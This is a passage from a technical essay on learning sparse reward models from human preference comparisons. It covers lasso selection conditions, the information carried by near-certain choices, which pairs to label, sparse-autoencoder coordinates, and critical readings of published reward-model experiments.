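Including formality does little damage to the reward itself, raising the empirical error from $48\beta^2$ to $49\beta^2$. The smallest eigenvalue of the four features' Gram matrix is 0.31, so the features are fairly easy to tell apart in the data. With a large enough dataset, an analyst could correct the support by deleting small weights after the fit, since the weight on formality shrinks with $\beta$ while the relevant weights approach their true values.

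Whether the condition holds depends on the signs of the weights. If labellers disliked completeness, the sum would be $0.4+0.4-0.4=0.4$ and the estimator would leave formality out. The condition also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of relevant features grows. With twenty uncorrelated relevant features whose weights have the same sign, an irrelevant feature breaks the condition if its correlation with each of them exceeds 0.05. The running example has 2,028 irrelevant features that could do so.

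Length and detail, by contrast, satisfy the condition. If detail matters and length doesn't, the sum is 0.98, but the margin is only 0.02, so even a little noise can cause a selection error. At 5,000 comparisons with $\beta=0.029$, the estimator gives length a non-zero weight about a third of the time. This proportion doesn't fall with more data if $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because the margin and the noise then shrink at the same rate. Reliable selection needs a penalty that shrinks more slowly, which adds bias to the relevant weights.

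In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright worked out how much data the lasso needs when Gaussian features satisfy mutual incoherence, a version of the condition that ignores signs. As the problem grows, the probability of finding the exact support tends to one above one sample size and to zero below another. For independent features with equal variances, the two sizes coincide at $2k\ln(d-k)$ plus smaller terms. (The abstract of the preprint leaves out the factor $k$.) In the running example, that is roughly 330 numerical labels. The theorem also requires the relevant weights to be large compared with the noise, which is much greater when the labels are one-bit choices.

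### How large a relevant weight must be

If a feature's weight is too small to stand out from the noise, the estimator can't reliably detect it, whatever conditions the correlations satisfy. In the idealised running example, the estimator sets a weight to zero if its unpenalised estimate is below about 0.115. The noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.028, so all twenty relevant features need true weights of at least 0.19 for a 95% chance that the estimator keeps every one of them.

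A weight of 0.19 turns an even choice into a 55:45 choice when the responses differ by one unit on that feature. Labellers could have a real and consistent preference slightly weaker than this, and the fitted support would often miss it. The minimum detectable weight is of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, so detecting weights half as large takes four times as many comparisons. Finding every relevant weight of 0.05 or more would take about 75,000 comparisons.

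These omissions have little effect on prediction, since a missed weight of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the empirical error. But if a developer inspects the support to check whether the reward model depends on, say, a patient's nationality, a zero weight doesn't prove that labellers ignored it.

### When labellers are nearly certain

The data also have to contain some disagreement, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a reward gap. Labelers are predicted to choose the higher-reward response 99.8% of the time when the gap is 6 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8, so telling these gaps apart would take thousands of labels.

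The upper bounds of Yao and colleagues contain the factor $\omega^2/\gamma^2$, where $\omega$ limits the size of the noise terms and $\gamma$ is half the minimum curvature. For Bradley–Terry choices their definitions give

$$\frac{\omega^2}{\gamma^2}=4\left(1+e^{BL/\sigma}\right)^2,$$

which grows roughly as $4e^{2BL/\sigma}$. Here $BL$ is the largest reward gap that the limits on weights and features allow. The factor is 55 when $BL/\sigma=1$, about 1,800 when it is 3, and about 89,000 when it is 5.

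The actual loss of information is much smaller than this suggests. The proof combines the lowest curvature in the permitted range with the largest possible noise. But under Bradley–Terry, the variance of the noise equals the curvature at the true gap, so near-certain choices have very little noise as well as low curvature. For the same difference in features, a pair with a gap of 5 provides about 1/38 of the information of an evenly matched pair, while the bound becomes about 5,600 times weaker as $BL/\sigma$ goes from 0 to 5.

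Evenly matched pairs aren't always the most informative, though, because the two responses may be nearly identical. Suppose two responses differ by $c$ on a single feature with weight $w$. The information about $w$ is $c^2$ multiplied by the curvature at a gap of $wc$. It is largest when the gap is about 2.4, where labellers pick the better response 92% of the time. Pairs with a gap of 1 or 5 provide less than half as much.

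### The scale of the features

Near-certain choices are a particular problem for the published version of the fast rate, because its assumptions require $L$ to be at least $\sqrt{d/2}$. In the running example, this makes $L$ at least 32, and the factor $\omega^2/\gamma^2$ exceeds $10^{28}$ when $B=\sigma=1$.

Keeping $L$ constant as $d$ grows, as Yao and colleagues do, leads to the opposite problem. Let $L=B=1$ and suppose the features vary equally and independently, so that each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is at most $1/d$. The estimate $\hat\theta=0$, which ignores the labels, then has an empirical error of

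$$\theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,\theta^*\ \le\ \frac{\|\theta^*\|_2^2}{d}\ \le\ \frac1d\approx0.0005.$$

Even ignoring its constant factor, the sparse rate $k\ln(d/k)/n$ falls below this only after about 190,000 comparisons. The typical reward gap is at most 0.022, and at that gap labellers prefer the better response only 50.6% of the time, so such a dataset would hardly be worth collecting.

The derivation of the fast rate avoided this conflict by limiting the reward gaps directly. One way to do this is to assume that no feature differs by more than 1 between the two responses in a pair and that the absolute weights sum to at most $R$. Every reward gap is then at most $R$, however many features there are, while $L$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$ and each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ can be as large as 1. The derivation then holds with $M=R$.

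This version no longer contradicts itself, but it is still pessimistic. With twenty relevant weights of 0.3 and features that independently differ by $+1$ or $-1$, the gap can reach 6, where the curvature is 0.0025, but only if all twenty features favour the same response. The typical gap is 1.3, and the average curvature over the pairs is about 0.19, some 75 times higher.

A better proof would use the average. Negahban, Ravikumar, Wainwright and Yu set out the tool for this in 2012 under the name of restricted strong convexity. It asks that, for error vectors in the cone that aren't too long,

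$$\mathcal L(\theta^*+\Delta)-\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\langle g,\Delta\rangle\ \ge\ c\,\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

for some constant $c>0$. The loss has to curve upwards over the dataset as a whole, so a few pairs with near-certain choices do no harm. They proved that logistic regression and similar models have this property, up to a small correction, when the features are random with light tails and the sample is large enough. Their argument should therefore give sparse reward models the fast rate $k\log d/n$ with a constant that depends on typical gaps instead of the largest conceivable one.

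### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can choose which responses labellers compare, though not what labellers care about. The most direct way to use this choice is to break up correlations between features. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.98, the developer could replace one pair in ten with a pair whose longer response is the less detailed one. If these new pairs have a correlation of $-0.98$, the overall correlation falls to 0.78 and the variance in the separating direction rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Separating the two weights then takes less than five times as much data as it would if the features were uncorrelated, down from 50 times.

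A second advantage of such pairs is that the features can differ a lot while the choice stays uncertain, because the rewards partly cancel when each response wins on a different feature. In the earlier four-feature example, accuracy has a weight of 2 and length a weight of $-1$, so a response that is 0.4 more accurate and 0.8 longer than its rival ties with it. Labellers' choices on pairs like this show how they trade accuracy against length, without any loss of curvature. Finding ties requires rough estimates of the weights, so the developer would have to collect labels in rounds. The theorems above assume that the pairs don't depend on the labels, which holds within a round but not across the combined dataset.

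Rewriting a response to change one feature can produce these pairs, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit data in which the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. They prove that the model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, and editing violates that independence. The model can still hold without independence if labellers compare the original and the edited version without knowing which is which, because it describes only the probability of each choice given the pair. The risk is greatest when a pipeline automatically records the edited version as the winner, because the label then reflects the editing process rather than a human choice.

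Labellers can also explain their choices. The method of Hwang and colleagues converts a short reason, such as "it picks up the large box", into a direction in feature space. It then trains the reward so that movement along that direction accounts for the preference and the remaining features contribute little. They tested it on simulated robot tasks in which size and colour always went together during training but not during testing. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines in these tests. A reason adds information that the choice doesn't contain, so it can help even when the correlation is perfect. The evidence comes from robotics, and a stated reason helps only if it is the labeller's real one.

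Pukdee and colleagues propose two measures for judging a whole dataset. The first is the margin, which is the size of the reward gap between two responses. A larger margin can tolerate more estimation error before the predicted order flips. The second is connectivity, which is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their disagreement about gaps in the training pairs to their disagreement on the responses that matter at test time. For a linear head, this is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. If the candidates are all $k$-sparse, any two differ in at most $2k$ entries, and connectivity is closely related to the restricted eigenvalue.

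Simulations with 16 items and a small neural network varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity was low when those responses were much too easy or much too hard to beat. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

They also trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the heads on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction-following. A separate reward model labeled the test pairs.

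| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to poor connectivity with general instructions. That is plausible, but four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins are also suspiciously large. A margin of 10 would mean that labellers almost never disagree, but InstructGPT's labellers agreed only 73% of the time, so part of the margin probably comes from overfitting.

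Many pipelines increase the margin deliberately. They generate $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same source. When no single response is very likely, the reward that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers is approximately

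$$(N-1)\,\ln F(y)+\text{constant},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of responses that are no better than $y$. A response at the 90th percentile leads one at the 50th by 0.6 when $N=2$ and by 8.8 when $N=16$.

The new reward ranks responses in the same order as the original but has a different shape. If the original reward is a sparse weighted sum of a response's features, the new reward depends on the features only through that sum, but it is generally not linear in them. It also depends on which other responses the source tends to produce. The sparse random utility model is then only an approximation, even if labellers' preferences fit it perfectly.

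A larger $N$ also concentrates the comparisons on the few best responses, so the bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially with $N$. In simulations, large values of $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but $N=2$ did at least as well from 8,192 pairs up. At 131,072 pairs, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. There was no such reversal on UltraFeedback prompts, although 8,192 pairs with $N=2$ matched 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ using half as many generated responses.

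They conclude that developers should use a larger $N$ when labels are scarce, but this counts choosing the best response as one label. Finding the best response by tournament takes $N-1$ pairwise comparisons, not the roughly $\log_2N$ they suggest, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ would take 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, which need one each. The pipeline would also discard most of those answers, since it keeps only one pair from each tournament. A larger $N$ saves labelling effort only if people can pick the best of many responses almost as easily as the better of two, which is more realistic for images than for long texts.

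## In which coordinates could a reward be sparse?

A weight vector is sparse only in relation to a choice of coordinates. Take any rotation $R$ of the feature space, and replace each feature vector $\phi$ with $R\phi$ and the reward weights $\theta$ with $R\theta$. Rotations preserve inner products, so every response keeps its score:

$$\langle R\theta,R\phi\rangle=\langle\theta,\phi\rangle.$$

In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation turns weights of $(1,0)$ into $(0.71,0.71)$. In the running example, a random rotation increases the number of non-zero weights from 20 to 2,048.

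Suppose the twenty nonzero weights are 0.2 each. After the rotation, a typical weight is about 0.02, which is below the noise of 0.028 in each estimated weight of the idealised running example, so none of the rotated weights stands out from the noise. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 4 to about 32. Soft thresholding at 0.115 removes nearly all of the rotated weights and leaves an error of about 0.8, compared with 0.28 in the original coordinates. The rotation does not change the error of unrestricted maximum likelihood.

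Every linear reward is sparse in *some* coordinates. If the first axis points along $\theta^*$, the reward has only one non-zero weight. But choosing that axis requires knowing $\theta^*$, which is what we are trying to estimate from the comparisons. The sparsity assumption is therefore meaningful only if the analyst fixes the coordinates before seeing the labels and has some reason to think that preferences depend on only a few of them.

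### Methods that ignore the axes

An algorithm is rotation-invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights is one example, because rotating the weights along with the inputs changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the sum of squared weights. The fitted weights therefore rotate with the data. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, lists others, including unpenalised logistic regression, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a spherically symmetric random start.

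Ng proved that rotation-invariant algorithms can't exploit sparsity in the worst case. He constructed a problem with one relevant feature, in which the label is 1 whenever that feature exceeds a threshold. Any such algorithm needs a sample of at least order $d/\varepsilon$ to get its misclassification rate reliably below $\varepsilon$ on this problem. The algorithm does equally well on every rotated copy of the problem, so its sample has to be large enough to learn a threshold along any direction.

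The $\ell_1$ penalty isn't rotation-invariant, because the sum of absolute weights depends on the axes. Ng studied logistic regression with a limit on that sum and showed that, if some vector with $k$ non-zero weights predicts well, a sample that grows only logarithmically in $d$ and polynomially in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the weights is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of that vector's expected loss. The theorem assumes that every feature lies between $-1$ and $1$. Like the slow rate, it places no condition on correlations and concerns predictions rather than weights.

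In his experiments, he used 100 training examples with Gaussian features and chose the size of each penalty on held-out data. With one relevant feature, the $\ell_1$ method's error stayed low as the total number of features rose to 1,000, while the squared penalty's error rapidly approached 50%. With many features, the $\ell_1$ method was also clearly better when each weight was half the previous one, so that no weight was exactly zero. Yao and colleagues did not include a squared penalty in their synthetic tests, so these experiments add that comparison, though again under favourable conditions.

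A linear reward head trained by plain gradient descent from zero is rotation-invariant, with or without weight decay. It therefore treats a sparse reward and its rotated copy alike. (Adam, a common optimiser for language models, scales the step for each coordinate separately. That breaks the invariance but doesn't push weights to zero.)

However, the lower bound of order $d$ is for the worst-case dataset. Ng notes that support vector machines can work well with any number of features if the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread of the data. Similarly, if hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, a squared penalty may need far fewer than $d$ comparisons. An $\ell_1$ penalty has an advantage only if few features are relevant and the hidden states' variation isn't concentrated in a few directions.

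### Hidden units, dictionary features and named attributes

The raw hidden units are the simplest choice because they come with the language model, but there is little reason to expect preferences to depend on only a few of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to unrelated kinds of text. A preference for accuracy would then need weights on many units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also think individual dimensions of the activations are unlikely to have a special role. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy gains from an $\ell_1$ penalty on raw hidden units, though shrinkage alone could explain them.

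Another option is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the $K$ largest. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible and uses no preference labels. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the hidden space, and researchers often find that a feature responds to one recognisable theme.

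Switching to a dictionary changes the hypothesis about preferences as well as the coordinates. If $\hat h\approx h$, a reward $\langle\theta,h\rangle$ gives feature $j$ a weight equal to the inner product of $\theta$ and column $j$. Even when $\theta$ points along one column, the other columns are rarely all perpendicular to it, so nearly every weight is non-zero. Conversely, a reward with weights on only a few dictionary features isn't linear in $h$, because the encoder sets small activations to zero, so a linear head on $h$ usually can't represent it exactly.

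Developers can also use named attributes or the items of a rubric as coordinates. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier reward models that predict human ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combine the predictions in a weighted sum. The meaning of these coordinates doesn't depend on a training run. But people have to rate responses on every attribute, which is expensive and adds disagreement between raters.

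The table compares the three choices when twenty features matter, leaving out constant factors. The list of 100 attributes is illustrative.

| Coordinates | $d$ | $k\ln(d/k)$ | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.1, with sparsity | Without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2,048 | 93 | 9,300 | 205,000 |
| Dictionary features | 65,536 | 162 | 16,200 | 6.6 million |
| Named attributes | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

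With only 100 attributes, the developer hardly needs sparsity, because fitting all the weights takes about as many comparisons as a sparse fit on 2,048 hidden units. But the list may omit something labellers care about. An omitted feature with a weight of 0.2 and a mean square of 1, uncorrelated with every listed attribute, adds 0.04 to the error no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

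A dictionary has 32 times as many features as the hidden layer but raises $k\ln(d/k)$ by only 75%. By this measure, a reward that depends on 20 dictionary features takes about as many comparisons to estimate as one that depends on 41 hidden units. Using the dictionary therefore requires no more comparisons if it at least halves the number of relevant features, provided it behaves as the theory assumes.

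### Split, absorbed and rare features

Dictionary features often don't correspond to single concepts. Paulo and Belrose describe feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several more specific ones. If each of the twenty relevant features splits into ten, $k$ becomes 200 and $k\ln(d/k)$ rises from 162 to about 1,160. The number of comparisons needed to reach a typical error of 0.1 then rises from 16,200 to 116,000, which is more than half the 205,000 needed for an unrestricted fit on the hidden units.

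Absorption is a related problem. A dictionary may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general feature may stay off when "lion" appears. A reward that depends on the initial letter would then need a weight on both features. Each such exception increases $k$, even though the labellers' preference is no more complicated.

Some features in a dictionary may be near-duplicates or tend to occur together. Such features can violate the restricted eigenvalue and irrepresentable conditions, so the $\ell_1$ penalty may select the wrong feature or divide the weight among several.

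A feature's weight is also harder to estimate when the feature is rarely active, which the count of features doesn't capture. In a TopK dictionary with 65,536 features and $K=192$, the average feature is active on 0.29% of inputs. A dataset of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 responses, so the average feature is active in about 29 of them. If its activations have size 1 and it is never active in both responses of a pair, the noise in its estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.37 under weak preferences, compared with 0.028 for the hidden units in the idealised example.

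Missing a rare feature raises the average error only slightly, because the feature affects few pairs. The omission matters more if the feature marks dangerous advice, which may be uncommon in the comparisons but harmful to reward.

### SARM and SparseRM

Two papers at the AI conference AAAI 2026 used sparse autoencoders to build reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 models, taken at the last token of each sentence in 50 million sequences of web text. To build their reward model, SARM, they discarded the layers above the autoencoder and attached a linear head to its features. They then trained the head and the remaining layers of the language model with the Bradley–Terry loss on Skywork's dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the encoder fixed.

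The dictionary has 16 features for every hidden unit, or 65,536 in the largest SARM, whose encoder keeps 192 active for any one response. This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on factuality, safety and other tasks. On the leaderboard, a Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.8, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. ArmoRM, a reward model built on named attributes, scored 66.5. Two smaller SARMs, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, scored 62.5 and 64.2.

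These scores don't show that sparse reward weights help. SARM limits how many features are active for each response, but it doesn't penalize the head's weights, so all 65,536 can be non-zero. The baselines came from the leaderboard and differ from SARM in training as well as architecture. A better control would be the same truncated Llama with an ordinary dense head, trained on the same pairs.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. This is evidence that pretraining the encoder helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sparse features and how much from starting with a useful representation. On the 3-billion-parameter model, changing $K$ from 48 to 240 left the score between 62.0 and 62.9, so the exact degree of activation sparsity made little difference.

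Their best evidence for the dictionary is that its features can be used to control the reward model. When they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, the rewards of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of the other rewards hardly changed. A developer could adjust a reward model this way without retraining it, even if its weights aren't sparse.

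*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to selecting a few features. It left the language model frozen and used public autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 to count how often each dictionary feature was active in preferred and rejected responses. It then selected the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. The reward head, a small neural network with 512 hidden units, received the inner products of the hidden state with the decoder directions of those 256 features, not the feature activations themselves. Each version trained on about 1,000 labelled pairs.

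Liu and colleagues compared SparseRM with four reward models that they fine-tuned on the same three datasets using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods, and beat most of the others on the two safety datasets. It trained less than 1% as many parameters. They also tried different inputs to the same kind of head:

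| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected decoder directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Activations of dictionary features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Even with only about 1,000 training pairs, the whole hidden state did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Random directions came within three percentage points. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so they work well when preferred and rejected responses are already far apart, whatever the coordinates. Responses with clear-cut safety and truthfulness labels may be far apart in this way, which would make them a weak test of the sparsity assumption.

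The sparse rate also doesn't explain SparseRM's accuracy. The first layer of its head alone has $256\times512$ (about 131,000) weights, far more than the number of training pairs. Even on these tasks, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues selected fewer than 128 features from each group.

They did find an advantage when the reward models were used to filter training data for a language model. The selected directions beat the whole hidden state by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. They attribute this to features that are more reliable when responses differ from the training data. That could be right, but each safety dataset has about 1,000 test pairs, so sampling error alone could produce differences of this size.

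### Do dictionary features beat ordinary ones?

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a language model's activations. For the dictionary probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The baselines used the hidden units directly and included logistic regression with a squared penalty, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

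If a concept depended on only a few dictionary features, we would expect from Ng's theorem that the advantage would be largest when data are scarce. The researchers varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no meaningful average improvement at any size, nor with unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

In their main comparison, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, so that test results could not influence the choice. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with dictionary probes added, then compared the two choices on test data. With ample balanced data, they chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Probes with 128 features also did better than probes with 16, which suggests that the smaller set often left out useful information.

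The dictionary features also didn't make the probes robust. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the curve of 0.99 (the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one). On a French translation of the test, the area fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

These tasks should suit dictionaries, since many of them test for a single concept. A human preference may combine many concepts, so it could be harder to express with a few features. But probing tasks aren't preference datasets, and a better autoencoder could change the result. Among eight autoencoder designs released over about fourteen months, the newer ones did slightly better, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. The experiments make it unlikely that current dictionaries have a general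 advantage, but they don't rule out an advantage for rewards.

### Would another training run give the same features?

The theory requires the reward to be sparse in only one fixed dictionary. But if dictionaries trained on the same activations differ, a reward that is sparse in one may not be sparse in another, and the developer has no obvious reason to prefer one over the other.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a match in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. The overlap was lower for larger autoencoders than for smaller ones, and lower for the TopK design than for autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty on their activations.

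Later work suggests that the missing features matter less than this figure implies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, about 75% of the features from one run had a match in another. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

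The unstable features didn't recur individually, but together they covered similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same region of the hidden space. This is the rotation problem, confined to part of the space. A preference that depends on a stable feature can keep its single weight in a new dictionary, but a preference within an unstable subspace may need one weight in one dictionary and many in another.

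Unstable features mostly respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. These patterns can still matter to a reward model, because labellers can care about formatting. One possible remedy for the instability is to pool features from several runs and keep those that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way and, after brief further training, recovered nearly the usual reconstruction quality.

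An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million. But even at 50 million, only 29% of features in a 16,000-feature BatchTopK autoencoder had a close match in the reference, up from 2% at 5 million. For a 65,000-feature autoencoder with an ordinary ReLU activation, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

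SARM's autoencoders also trained on about 50 million activations, one from each sequence. The models and training details differ, so the 29% doesn't apply directly. Still, a developer who wants to read the reward weights as a list of human preferences should repeat the analysis with another dictionary and check that the same themes receive weight.

### When the backbone is trained too

An $\ell_1$ penalty on the reward head loses much of its force when developers also train the language model's other layers, its backbone, because the backbone can make the features larger while the weights become smaller:

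$$\theta_j\phi_j=\frac{\theta_j}{c}\cdot(c\,\phi_j)\qquad\text{for any }c>0.$$

If the backbone multiplies every feature by $c$ and every weight shrinks by the same factor, every reward stays the same, but the penalty $\beta\|\theta\|_1$ falls by a factor of $c$. In the example with twenty weights of 0.2 and $\beta=0.029$, the penalty is 0.116. With $c=1{,}000$, it falls to about 0.0001, but no weight becomes zero. When nothing limits the scale of the features, training can therefore bring the penalised loss of any reward arbitrarily close to its unpenalised loss.

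Paulo and Belrose note the same symmetry in ReLU networks, where multiplying a unit's input by a positive constant and dividing its output by the same constant changes nothing. Autoencoder training usually removes this symmetry by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1. A reward model needs a similar constraint, such as rescaling each feature to a mean square of 1 over the comparisons. Otherwise, training could easily lower the penalty without changing the reward by adjusting the scaling layer just before the head.

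Weight decay on the backbone also limits the scale, and it changes the effective penalty. Suppose the backbone multiplies a feature by an adjustable scale $a$ at a cost of $\frac{\lambda}{2}a^2$, and the head then multiplies it by $\theta$. For a combined weight of $w=a\theta$, the cheapest way to divide it between the two costs

$$\min_{a>0}\left(\frac{\beta|w|}{a}+\frac{\lambda}{2}a^2\right)=\frac32\,\lambda^{1/3}(\beta|w|)^{2/3}.$$

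This penalty rises more steeply near zero than $|w|$ does, so it can favour sparse combined weights more strongly. But it isn't convex, so the guarantees for the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator don't apply. Whether an $\ell_1$ penalty on the last layer produces sparsity then depends on how the rest of the network is regularised.

Even when the scale is fixed, the backbone still determines the coordinates. It could compute the entire reward as one feature, leaving the head with a single non-zero weight ($k=1$). The backbone would still have to learn how to compute that feature from the comparisons, so $k$ would not indicate how many labels were needed.

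A developer who wants the sparse guarantees can train the backbone on one set of comparisons, freeze it, and fit the penalised head on another. Training both on the same labels would make the features depend on the label noise, and the bounds on gradient noise would no longer apply. Splitting the data avoids this, but it leaves fewer comparisons for the head, and the reward must still be sparse in the features the backbone learned.

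## How many features do human preferences depend on?

In the running example, 20 of the 2,048 features matter. If 200 did, the sparse rate would require about 46,500 comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 in a reward gap, up from 9,300. An unrestricted fit would need 205,000 in either case, so the advantage of sparsity would fall from a factor of 22 to about 4. Researchers can't directly observe $k$, the number of features that matter, so they have to infer it from how well reward models with few features predict people's choices and from what psychologists and economists know about choice in general.

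### Penalised reward models on real comparisons

Yao and colleagues tested the $\ell_1$ penalty on two public datasets, rm-static and SHP. For rm-static, human labellers chose between two machine-written responses in each of about 76,300 pairs. SHP pairs human-written Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

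In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned the whole network and penalised only the weights of the reward head. They averaged results over five runs for the two smaller models and three for the largest.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, with penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
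| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The gains are between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, but the comparison favours the penalty. Yao and colleagues tried thirteen penalty sizes, from about 0.00003 to 8, and reported the test accuracy of the one with the highest average. They mention no validation set, so they seem to have chosen the penalty on the test data. If the penalty had no effect and the averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of thirteen would still beat the baseline by about 0.5 points on average.

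Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On rm-static, the penalised models beat the baseline over a wide range of penalty sizes, and a smooth curve fitted to all the runs peaked 0.9 points above the baseline for both models plotted. One lucky setting couldn't produce that pattern, but it could appear if the five unpenalised runs used as the baseline for every setting scored low by chance.

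Even a real gain would be weak evidence about $k$, because a trainable backbone can lower the penalty by rescaling the features instead of setting weights to zero.

### What the number of selected weights means

A second set of experiments comes closer to the theory. Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B, trained only a linear head on its 2,048 hidden units, and fixed the penalty in advance at $\beta=0.5/\sqrt n$. They report that the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% and helped at every sample size they tried. It also left few weights non-zero:

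| Dataset | $n=800$ | $n=3{,}200$ |
|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 4.5% (about 92 weights) | 7.5% (about 154) |
| SHP | 4.2% (about 86) | 7.2% (about 147) |

These counts don't measure the true $k$, which depends on the labellers and the features and stays the same when a developer buys more labels. The number of selected weights, however, rose by about 70% when the sample grew fourfold. That number also depends on the cutoff below which the analyst counts a weight as zero, since gradient-based training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. Yao and colleagues don't give their cutoff.

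Some of the selected weights may reflect only noise. Suppose the labels were coin flips, the hidden units were uncorrelated, and each unit's difference had a root mean square of 0.5 over the compared pairs. The slope of the loss along each weight would then have a standard deviation of $0.25/\sqrt n$, half the size of the penalty. A weight becomes non-zero when the size of its slope exceeds the penalty, which would happen about 4.6% of the time if the noise were normally distributed. On these assumptions, random labels would produce as many non-zero weights as 800 real comparisons did. Yao and colleagues don't report the scale of the hidden units, so the real share of noise could be much smaller or larger.

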